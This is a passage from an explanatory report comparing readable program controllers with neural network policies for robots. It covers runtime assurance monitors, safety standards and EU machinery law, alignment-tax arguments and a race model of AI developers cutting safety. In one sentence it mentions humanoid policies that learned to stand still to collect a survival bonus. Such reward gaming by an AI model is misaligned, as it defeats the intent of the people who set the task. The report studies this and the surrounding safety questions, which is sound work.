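| 0.5 | 4.8 cm | 5.8 cm |
| 1 | 0 | 11.7 cm |
| 2 | 0 | 23.3 cm |

Someone who reads only the formula can predict the drone's position to within the distance in the last column. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 doubles that distance and doesn't help the heavy drone. Without any limit, the network can cancel the program's command and replace it with its own, so a reader can no longer predict the drone's behavior from the formula.

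The network covers the representation gap as far as the limit allows, and it can cover part of the interface gap if it receives data from sensors that the program doesn't use. An integral term would remove the heavy drone's error with one extra gain, so a network makes sense only for errors that nobody can describe in a short formula, such as those caused by turbulent air near a wall.

#### Learned gains

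A network can instead choose the formula's gains from moment to moment, as *TACO* does for drones. The formula keeps the same structure, and an engineer can restrict each gain to a range, say 5 to 15 for the position gain.

Setting the gains gives the network less power than adding a correction. If the drone is exactly on its path, the errors are zero, and the formula outputs the same command whatever the gains are. So the network can't push a correctly positioned drone away. For the same reason, it can't remove the heavy drone's error. The highest allowed gain only reduces that error from 9.8 to 6.5 cm.

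Without a limited range for the gains, the network could produce almost any command whenever the error isn't zero, and reading the formula would reveal little about how the drone behaves. Limiting the range does not prove that the drone is stable, however. Each fixed set of gains may be safe, but changing them at the wrong moments can add energy to an oscillation, as a child does on a swing.

#### Networks that follow a planner's footholds

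For walking robots, the program can plan the steps and leave the leg movements to a network. In 2024 Jenelten and colleagues did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal with a method called Deep Tracking Control. A planner with an explicit model of the robot calculates where the feet should land, and a network moves the joints to reach these footholds. The network is trained in simulation with a reward that depends on how closely the feet land on them.

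The planner helps most on stepping stones and gaps, where a robot that learns by trial and error rarely finds a valid foothold. The network, in turn, compensates for the simplified physics that limits engineered controllers. Jenelten and colleagues reported that the combined controller stepped accurately on stepping stones and gaps, and was more robust than engineered controllers on slippery and soft ground.

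When a program plans the footholds and a neural network then follows them, a person can read where the robot is supposed to step, but not how it will react when a foot slips. The network may miss the planned foothold, because the reward encourages accuracy without enforcing it. In Boston Dynamics' Spot, the predictive controller instead runs after the network, so an engineer can still read and change the limits on the forces, whatever motion the network proposes.

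### A verified controller that takes over

In runtime assurance, a network controls the robot until a simple check finds that its next command might be unsafe. A backup controller then takes over. This switching rule requires a set of states from which the backup is proven to be able to keep the robot safe.

```
at every step:
    work out all the states that the network's command could lead to
    if every one of them is in S:  carry out the network's command
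    otherwise:                     carry out the backup's command
```

A robot that starts in S never leaves it, because the check allows the network's command only if the robot would stay in S, and the backup keeps the robot in S by definition. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so the network can be any size. But it requires a correct bound on the errors in the physics model and a reliable estimate of the robot's state. If a neural network estimates the state from camera images, the proof holds only if those estimates are accurate.

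Machine-safety standards already require simple protective functions in many factories. Runtime assurance lets a person read the limits on a robot's behavior, but not what the robot will do within them.

#### The cost of a cautious check

The check reduces performance when S leaves out states that are in fact safe. Consider a wheeled robot that can see 4 metres ahead and needs 0.1 seconds to react. It can stop in time if

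v × 0.1 + v² / (2 × braking) ≤ 4

where v is its speed. Suppose it can really brake at 4 metres per second squared, but the engineer can guarantee only 2 because the floor may be wet. The true limit on its speed is 5.3 metres per second, and the check allows 3.8. The robot loses 28% of its top speed even if it never meets an obstacle.

Walking robots lose more performance because they can't simply brake. If the body is modelled as a weight one metre above the ground, with the toes 10 cm ahead of it, the robot can stop without another step only if v × √(1/9.81) is at most 0.1 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. This limits the speed to about 0.31 metres per second, so a backup controller that only balances on the spot would restrict the robot to a very slow walk. A faster robot needs a backup that can take steps, and someone must then verify the stepping on every kind of ground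 the robot may meet.

Runtime assurance lets the network achieve its usual return, minus the loss from interventions, but it doesn't close any of the program's gaps. The loss may be very small if the backup covers all ordinary situations, but a backup that covers only slow movements can remove most of the robot's speed.

A takeover can also do harm. Control might switch back and forth many times a second at the edge of S, so engineers usually return control only once the robot is well inside S. Lai and colleagues measured a related problem in a system without safety proofs. When a failure signal made a language model replace the running code with a new, untested script, the change made more episodes fail than it rescued. Letting the language model recover step by step instead raised success on RoboCasa365 from 65.6% to 77.3%.

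### Programs that help only during training

Programs can also help train a network without becoming part of the finished controller. The most common example is the reward function, which is usually a short formula, such as one that rewards a racing drone for progress toward the next gate.

In Eureka (2023), a language model writes several reward functions, a training algorithm trains a policy with each, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Fu and colleagues note that a large body of work uses language models in this way, with a separately trained policy controlling the robot. This method can reduce the network's own performance shortfall, but it requires only a good description of the goal, not a good program for controlling the robot.

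A readable reward doesn't make the behaviour predictable. The survival bonus in Mania and colleagues' humanoid task was easy to read, but it became obvious only after training that the robots would stand still to collect it.

#### Rules that guide exploration

Code can also guide what a network tries during training. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), one language model watches recordings of the robot and suggests improvements, and another turns the suggestions into a short rule. For part of training, the robot carries out the network's action plus a correction from the rule. This is the reverse of residual reinforcement learning, in which the network corrects the program. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns from the corrected actions, and the finished network runs without the rule.

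In the MountainCar test task, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Ordinary soft actor-critic learned to stand still because the task deducts points for moving. A version with a bonus for visiting new states found a solution after about 80,000 steps. When a rule guided the network between steps 50,000 and 53,000, it scored well almost immediately and kept the rocking motion after the guidance ended. Ma and colleagues also varied the timing and found that early guidance of moderate length worked best, because short guidance had little effect and long guidance kept the network from finding better actions.

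A network isn't necessary for this task, because a one-line program that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving gets it up the hill. Training a network with such a rule and then discarding the rule loses readability, although the network may use a little less energy.

The results on the simulated humanoid are a better reason to use the method. The rule supplied a simple wave-like leg motion between steps 700,000 and 800,000. The guided network then overtook the others and ran on two legs, while ordinary soft actor-critic hopped on one. Early in training, the guided network had learned more slowly than the ordinary one. The paper attributes this to the robot's poor balance, which made guidance ineffective, but it also reports that guidance had not yet begun at that point.

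Ma and colleagues prove that training still converges to the best policy if the guided policy is at least as good as the unguided one in every state. In practice, nobody can check this condition for every state of a humanoid.

A working program can also produce training data. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) proposes running programs on many layouts at once and training VLAs on the successful recordings, which include the reason for each action. A VLA trained this way could still be unreadable, even though the decisions it learned from are readable.

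### Where the unreadable part goes

The kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365 give the clearest evidence that a combined controller can leave the hard part to the network. Across all 50 tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, and adding frozen code written by Opus raised this by about 12 points, to about 35%. A newer learned policy, Awomo-0.5I, reached 64.4% on the official leaderboard without any code, 41 points above π0.5. Adding the best frozen code from three language models raised that only to 65.6%. In that test, the learned policy controlled the robot for 81% of all steps and took part in 98.5% of the successful episodes.

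Step-by-step rescue produced the larger gain, 11.7 points over the frozen code, but it required a language model during the run, which adds another part that nobody can read in advance.

On the memory tasks, by contrast, performance rose when ordinary code replaced the VLA. The results for instructions and positions in LIBERO-PRO fall in between, since code handled many of the changes but the VLA was still useful for some grasps. The interpretability tax therefore shrinks most where a VLA fails to retain information, follow a new instruction or detect that an object has moved.

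Combined designs don't always use the neural network for the most delicate movements. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary functions did not replace the VLA for contact tasks such as turning taps and placing objects in tight spaces. But in the RoboDojo tests by Lai and colleagues, the learned policy was used in 17% of the successful precision episodes and 70% of the successful episodes that tested new scenes. Their frozen code solved 90 of 160 precision episodes, mostly with ordinary motions. Which movements need a network seems to depend partly on how good the available functions are.

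To inspect such a controller, a person needs to know when the code can call the network and what the network may do until it returns control, and frozen code can show both. In the RoboDojo test, the code called the learned policy in 22 of the 42 tasks. In the other 20, a reader could check every motion command in advance, and only the networks that find objects remained unreadable.

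## Machinery safety certification and the demand for readable controllers

European machinery law and the main robot standards don't require the policy that moves a robot to be readable. If they did, companies would have to use readable controllers even where a neural policy performs better. The strictest requirements in these rules apply to safety functions, such as stopping when someone comes too close. A short program can usually perform such a function alongside the neural network, which is a form of runtime assurance. This works less well for robots that can't stop safely.

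### How standards grade a safety function

Each safety function has its own reliability target. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions from a to e by how often they may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the worst permitted rate, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year of continuous running |
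| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Engineers choose a level by asking how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are near it and whether they could get out of the way. Serious injury, frequent exposure and a realistic chance of escape lead to level d.

These rates describe random hardware failures. Software fails because of mistakes, so IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets rules for how software is written and tested. The rules get stricter over four safety integrity levels. The second, SIL 2, covers the same failure rates as level d. Engineers trace each written requirement to the code that fulfils it, restrict code constructs that are hard to analyse, and run tests that execute every statement. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard advises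 against using AI to correct faults.

A neural network fits these rules badly because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. The cart-pole network of Vos and Verwer has no branches, so a single test run executes every statement in it but shows almost nothing about how it behaves on other inputs. Testing alone can't provide enough evidence either, because showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. The standards therefore create demand for readable programs, but only within the safety function.

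### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots (Part 1) and the installations that contain them (Part 2). ISO published the new Part 1 on 4 February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to a robot manufacturer's account in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, the new one requires more than 20, and every manufacturer has gaps to close.

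The old edition generally required level d with "category 3", a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, writes that the new edition has largely dropped this rule and gives each safety function its own level. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* still lists level d with category 3 as a minimum, with two SIL 2 alternatives, one of which allows at most 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years. Level d therefore probably remains the norm for the more important functions.

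Weak robots face somewhat lighter requirements, so a weak motor can provide some of the safety that software would otherwise have to provide. Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian workplace insurer INAIL, explain that the standard now sorts robots into two classes by the arm's maximum capability, ignoring any limits its safety functions impose. An engineer writing in ELE Times mentions allowances for robots under 10 kg that move slower than 250 millimetres per second and push with less than 50 newtons.

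Freda and Pera also note that manufacturers can build safety functions into the robot or add them as external devices. An external device can't depend on how the robot plans its motion, so it works equally well with a neural policy. The same rules apply in the United States, where the national standard, ANSI R15.06-2025, reproduces both parts of ISO 10218 in full.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

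The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets a list of health and safety requirements before they sell it. For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, manufacturers do this check themselves.

An independent body must take part in the assessment if the machine belongs to one of six listed categories. Two of these cover safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For built-in systems, the independent check covers only the learned safety system. Ordinary logic units for safety functions are on a second, less strict list. Their makers can do the check themselves if they follow harmonised standards,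 which are European standards that the EU has recognised as a way to meet the law.

The table shows what this means for a robot arm whose manufacturer buys a laser scanner and a safety controller that are already approved.

| What protects people | What moves the arm | Who checks the robot before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and a short stopping program | Program policy | Manufacturer |
| Laser scanner and a short stopping program | Neural policy | Manufacturer |
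| Network that finds people in camera images | Program policy | Independent body, for the person-finding system |
| Network that finds people in camera images | Neural policy | Independent body, for the person-finding system |

The choice of motion policy doesn't affect the last column. The extra scrutiny applies to finding people in images, where a readable program is least likely to work well. A laser scanner avoids the problem by measuring distances, but it can't tell a person from a trolley, so it stops the robot more often than necessary.

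Some requirements do apply to the motion policy. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A separate program that checks the arm's position and speed can do much to meet these requirements without anyone having to read the network.

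The European Union comes closest to asking for readable code in its rules on the manufacturer's technical file. Authorities with a good reason can demand the "source code or programming logic" of safety-related software, and the definition of source code requires it to be understandable to humans. A neural network's weights would not meet that definition, but the rule doesn't apply to a motion policy that has no safety role.

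### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most robot makers stop training a network before they sell it. It isn't obvious that such a network still evolves.

According to the Parliament's text of April 2023, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), learned safety systems need an outside check because of traits such as dependence on data, opacity and autonomy. The text would exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

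Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the evolution took place during training, so most machine-learning components will fall under the stricter rules. This is one firm's reading and has no official force, but a frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning.

If that reading is right, readability alone doesn't exempt a controller, because the legal category depends on how the controller was made rather than on its form. A decision tree distilled from a network is still a product of machine learning, so it would be included. A script written by a language model might fall outside the category, since it is ordinary code that can't learn. A short tree would still be easier for an independent examiner to check, which may be the larger practical advantage of readability.

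### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some built into products. A machine with a learned safety function would have had to comply with both the AI Act and EU machinery law, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended most of this overlap. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it has applied since 27 July.

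Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the legal text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. One requirement is that the system be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. That could increase demand for readable safety functions, though a user can interpret an output such as "person at 1.2 metres" without being able to read the network that produced it.

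The Omnibus also changed which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. A system counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only automate or optimise something are excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

If a certified monitor can stop a robot arm regardless of what its neural motion policy does, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the policy endangers nobody. This argument fails without the monitor, so the definition gives manufacturers a reason to add a separate check rather than make the policy readable.

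Harmonised standards for learned safety functions in machines don't exist yet, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August. Until they do, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has recognised some. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that manufacturers must meanwhile assess risks against current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It classifies uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

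### A robot arm with a speed-and-separation monitor

Suppose a neural policy controls an arm that packs boxes where people sometimes walk past. A speed-and-separation monitor makes sure the arm can always stop before a person reaches it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ANSI lists the requirements for these collaborative uses among the additions to ISO 10218.

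The distance the monitor has to keep is the sum of four parts:

```
needed distance = person's speed * (reaction time + braking time)
                + arm's speed * reaction time
                + arm's braking distance
                + safety margin
```

Engineers normally assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The other numbers here are invented. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands is 0.2 metres. For an arm moving at v metres per second, the whole monitor is then:

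```
every few milliseconds:
    d = distance to the nearest person, from the laser scanner
    v = measured speed of the fastest part of the arm
    needed = 0.36 + 0.42*v + 0.1*v*v
    if d < needed, or a sensor has failed:  brake
```

An engineer can read this program, trace every line to a requirement and test it thoroughly. The program doesn't use the network's inputs, outputs or weights. At the arm's top speed of 2 metres per second, the required distance between a person and the arm is 1.6 metres. When someone comes closer, ordinary uncertified software can slow the network's commands so the brake rarely engages.

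| Distance to the nearest person | Highest speed | Loss of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m or more | 2.0 m/s | 0% |
| 1.2 m | 1.48 m/s | 26% |
| 1.0 m | 1.19 m/s | 41% |
| 0.8 m | 0.87 m/s | 57% |
| 0.6 m | 0.51 m/s | 75% |
| 0.36 m or less | stopped | 100% |

The arm's average speed falls by about 6% if somebody stands 0.8 metres away for a tenth of the shift, and by 28% if they stand there for half of it. A monitor suits a packing station that people occasionally walk past, but not one where a person works next to the arm all day.

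A program policy would lose the same speed, because the formula does not depend on how the arm chooses its motion. The loss therefore comes from the safety requirement and is not part of the interpretability tax.

One possible advantage of a program is that, if the arm follows a fixed script, the engineer can measure its braking along the actual path. How quickly an arm can brake depends on its posture and load, and a neural policy may adopt any posture, so the engineer has to assume the worst one. If the measured braking is 8 metres per second squared instead of 5, the needed distance at full speed falls from 1.6 to 1.21 metres. This gain comes from the predictable path, so a monitor that confines a neural policy to a small set of postures could recover much of it.

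### Robots that can't simply stop

Stopping can also be the wrong response. If an arm traps someone's hand against a table, it has to let go. Suppose the hand and the gripper together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. An arm that halts 2 millimetres too late then keeps pressing with 150 newtons until it backs off. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger "safeguard movements". Backing away from a contact is still simple enough for a short certified program.

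Walking robots are harder to stop safely because a humanoid that loses power mid-stride falls over. If it is 1.7 metres tall and falls like a rigid pole, it can hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second. Cutting the power is therefore not a safe stop when someone is close by. The robot has to keep balancing until it has crouched or sat down, so people's safety depends partly on the balance controller.

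Under the Machinery Regulation, machines must be stable enough not to overturn or fall during use. A safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Balancing seems to fit that definition when the machine could fall on someone. If so, an independent body must examine any trained network that does the balancing. A hand-written balance controller would avoid the learned-system category, which is the strongest case for saying that the law creates demand for program policies.

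The program might nevertheless be the more dangerous choice. At the failure rates from ControlHarbor's push test, a humanoid that received one such push per hour would fall about 0.325 times an hour with the best program and 0.05 times with the randomised network. Level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. The program's rate is 325,000 times that limit and the network's is 50,000 times. Neither could pass on these results, and requiring readability would make the controller easier to inspect but more likely to fall.

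Some hazards have nothing to do with distance or speed. A monitor like the one on the packing arm would not detect that a kitchen robot had left a knife at the edge of a table or was pouring boiling water into a plastic bag. Engineers can add checks for particular dangers, such as a limit on how far the robot may tilt a kettle, but they have to anticipate each one. Being able to read the plan in advance therefore has safety value in such tasks that a separate monitor can't fully replace.

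### Standards for machines that balance

Existing standards largely don't cover walking robots, although these robots already work in industrial facilities. According to a proposal for a new ISO standard, circulated by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

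Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta, a component supplier, sits on the working group and writes that the main difficulty is designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability. By June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change much of the content. According to the German standards body DIN, work on the European version began on 9 January 2026.

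A study group convened by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. According to The Robot Report, the group wants measurable stability criteria, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather (2025) also lists dynamic stability among the risks that current standards overlook.

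The kind of rule these groups choose will affect the demand for program policies. A standard that requires certain test results, such as a maximum number of falls under specified pushes, would treat programs and networks alike, while one that applied the software rules of IEC 61508 to the balance controller would strongly favour programs.

Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, manufacturers have to rely on general requirements, and the simplest way to meet them is to keep people away from anywhere the robot could reach or fall. A humanoid behind a fence or laser scanner can use whichever walking policy performs best, but it can't hand things to people or work beside them, and those are among the main reasons for building a robot in human shape.

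## The cost under commercial competition

European machinery law and the main robot standards don't require a readable motion policy, so companies can choose between a program and a network on commercial grounds. AI safety researchers argue more generally that if a safer method performs worse, competition will push companies to drop it.

### Kinds of alignment tax

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want, relative to an unaligned one. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies might pay it because someone persuades them or because they all agree to. Researchers can reduce it by improving methods that are already easy to align, or by making the dominant methods easier to align. For robot controllers, a law requiring readable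 programs would make companies pay the tax, and better program search would reduce it.

Leike (2022) separates three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He was then working on language models at OpenAI, and the robot column here extends his scheme.

| Tax | Language models | Robot controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | lower scores after alignment training | fewer successes or slower motion |
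| Development | human feedback, computing and researchers' time | writing, tuning and maintaining the program |
| Time to deployment | months between the raw model and the product | time until the program works well enough to sell |

Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model behind it. The work took about nine months the first time, and by 2022 the team could repeat it in about three.

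Any of these taxes can be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw model with 175 billion. A readable robot program could have a positive performance tax but a negative development tax if engineers can debug it faster than a network. The interpretability tax counts only performance, so it can exceed what a company gives up overall.

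Leike also suggests expressing lost performance as the extra computing needed to win it back. If a model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike writes 40%, but the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.)

A robot can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts only if its failures are harmless. A program that places 90 parts in 100 attempts needs 5.6% more attempts to place as many parts as a network that places 95. But a robot can't undo dropping a glass, whereas a language model can discard a bad answer before anyone sees it.

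### The argument from competition

The argument has four steps.

1. The safer method costs performance, money or time.
2. Buyers reward performance more than they reward the added safety.
3. Rivals can skip the safer method.
4. Buyers therefore move to the rivals, and the company that kept the safer method has to drop it or lose its market.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the tax is very small or if every company has to pay it. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for language models, because customers can switch suppliers easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

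Companies face commercial pressure even without competitors. Leike points out that a worse model is worth less to customers even if they have no alternative, and that a company loses sales with every day of delay.

A small performance advantage will probably win over buyers more slowly in robotics than in software. A factory that changes the controller of an installed robot has to test the production line again and may have to redo its risk assessment.

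The tax also matters less when it applies to only a small part of the final product's cost. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete in a market. If that research normally costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax only raises it to 11%. Similarly, if robot welding makes up 1% of the cost of a car, making it 10% more expensive adds 0.1% to the cost of the car. But if the welding robot is 10% slower and holds up the whole line, the factory can lose up to a tenth of its output.

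### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model the argument as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

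Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its AI more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

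```
s * e / μ = 1 / n     so     s = μ / (e * n),  but never more than 1
```

Full safety always reduces capability by one unit, so when μ is large, this loss is small compared with the differences in skill. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose full safety if the loss is at most half the range of capabilities, but five such teams do so only if it is at most a fifth.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2.

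| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that more knowledge raises it too. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety is worthwhile. More teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

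The robot market differs from this race in two ways that give companies less reason to cut safety. The second-best robot still sells, so a company loses less by coming second. And a company whose robot injures someone pays most of the damages, while in the model a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The model's basic result, that teams accept a tax when it is small compared with their differences in skill, doesn't depend on either difference, so it probably applies to robots too.

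### An adoption decision in euros

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells packing robots and can control them with a network or with a readable program whose success rate is 5 percentage points lower. Each point is worth 0.4 million euros a year in undamaged goods and saved labour, so the program costs the company 2 million. It also saves 3 million on certification and debugging, so the company keeps the program and is 1 million better off.

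Now suppose that rivals sell similar robots and customers compare success rates. Each point lost then also moves 0.4 million euros of sales to rivals, so a point is worth 0.8 million in total. The program's five-point lower success rate now costs the company 4 million euros, more than the 3 million the program saves, so the company drops it. The company would have kept the program if a point had been worth less than 0.6 million euros, or if the gap had been less than 3.75 points.

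The next table shows the company's yearly profit, in millions of euros, when it has one rival with the same costs. Profits are relative to a market in which both companies use networks.

| | Rival uses a program | Rival uses a network |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses a program | +1 | −1 |
| Company uses a network | +2 | 0 |

Each company earns more with a network, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose networks and earn 0, although each would earn 1 million if both used programs. A voluntary agreement to use programs is fragile because either company can gain a million by breaking it.

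Under a rule that binds both companies, neither can win customers from the other by using a network, so the 2 million in shifted sales drops out of the calculation. Each company loses 2 million in performance but saves 3 million, which leaves it 1 million better off.

The rule works less well if the program performs much worse than the network. With a 10-point loss, each company would lose 4 million and save 3 million, so the rule would make both poorer. It would then make sense only if readable controllers protected people outside the sale, such as pedestrians. The rule must also cover all competitors, because if a foreign supplier can still sell robots with networks, the domestic companies are back in the top right cell of the table.

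Liability can have the same effect without a rule about controllers. If an insurer charged 1.5 million euros a year more for a robot that nobody can inspect, the program would save the company 4.5 million. This is more than the 4 million loss, so the company would keep the program even with strong rivals. The insurer would need evidence that readable controllers cause fewer or cheaper accidents, but comparisons of programs and networks have so far measured performance.

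### What companies chose in 2025 and 2026

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a neural network with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ in the company's humanoid. The network runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced and coordinate its joints.

Figure's reasons are about performance. Conventional humanoids have separate controllers for walking and for handling objects, so they walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure says these transitions are slow and brittle because lifting an object changes the robot's balance and stepping changes its reach. In the company's four-minute demonstration, the robot emptied and loaded a dishwasher, walked while carrying dishes and closed a drawer with its hip.

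The Decoder noted that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the video took. These omissions matter to a buyer because the task has 61 actions. If each succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the whole task only 54% of the time.

The case is weaker evidence for the argument from competition than it looks, because the C++ code was hardly readable. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 300 hours. It was a long software stack, like the engineered controllers that neural networks replaced in four-legged robots and racing drones.

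Humanoids are also a small part of the market. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that customers bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Many of these did no productive work because research institutions bought them or companies used them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant.

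IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The IFR breaks these down by country, not by type of controller, so the figures don't show the market share of neural policies. Mint's *Can AI robots fix manufacturing’s toughest automation problems?* describes the traditional industrial robot as one that repeatedly handles specific parts in a specific way. For that kind of work, a script gives up little or no performance, and a neural network would have to recoup its training cost.

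#### Reasons to keep explicit controllers

Factories judge robots on more than their success rate. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* states that humanoids will have to match conventional automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance cost. Interplas Insights' *The top 3 robotic trends for 2026*, which presents the robot maker FANUC's view, says buyers increasingly look at the total cost of owning a robot, including downtime.

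A readable program could save money by shortening downtime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stopped production line costs 10,000 euros an hour and the robot causes one stop a week. If engineers find the fault an hour sooner each time because they can read the code, the program saves 520,000 euros a year. A network that caused far fewer stops would cancel this advantage.

Predictability and liability are further reasons a factory might reject a neural network. In *Safety and security demand robust governance*, written for the IFR, Heer says that robots using machine learning don't always behave the same way twice, so workers may rely on a predictability that no longer exists. The IFR's list of trends also mentions deep-learning "black boxes" whose results even their developers may be unable to explain, and unclear liability when something goes wrong. These are an association's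 general concerns, and they don't show that any particular factory rejected a network because of them.

*The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* (Kulkarni, 2026), an opinion article, argues that specialised industrial robots deliver measurable value today while humanoids remain an ambition. Specialised robots can use neural networks too, so the argument supports narrow tasks more than readable code.

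#### Reasons to adopt networks

Companies turn to learned systems mainly where a fixed script can't do the job. Mint reports that manufacturers increasingly make parts that vary slightly or arrive in different positions, and that AI robots can pick such parts out of a bin and align them. The alternative to a network here may be a person rather than a program with a slightly lower success rate. In the adoption example, a program that can't handle the parts at all would lose far more than 5 points, and no saving on certification would make up for that.

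Warehouses are another early market. According to Rocking Robots' *New IFR position paper AI in robotics*, logistics is among the most active areas for AI robots because of high demand, available investment and relatively controlled surroundings. The IFR also claims, in RoboticsTomorrow's *AI In Robotics*, that companies often recover their investment sooner with AI than without it. Robot makers belong to the IFR, so this claim needs support from independent figures.

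Roboticists disagree about which approach will be profitable. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025), who works at Berkeley and Ambi Robotics, argues that conventional engineering can make up for the shortage of robot training data. The Robot Report contrasts his position with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids trained on large amounts of data to replace factory workers within a few years. Even if Goldberg is right, explicit controllers may be a temporary choice, because working robots can record the data that later networks need.

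Robot companies can give up readable programs, and some have switched to neural networks for better performance. But buyers also pay for uptime and predictable behaviour, and a readable program can offer both. The second step of the argument is therefore weaker for factory robots than for language models.

### Cheaper programming

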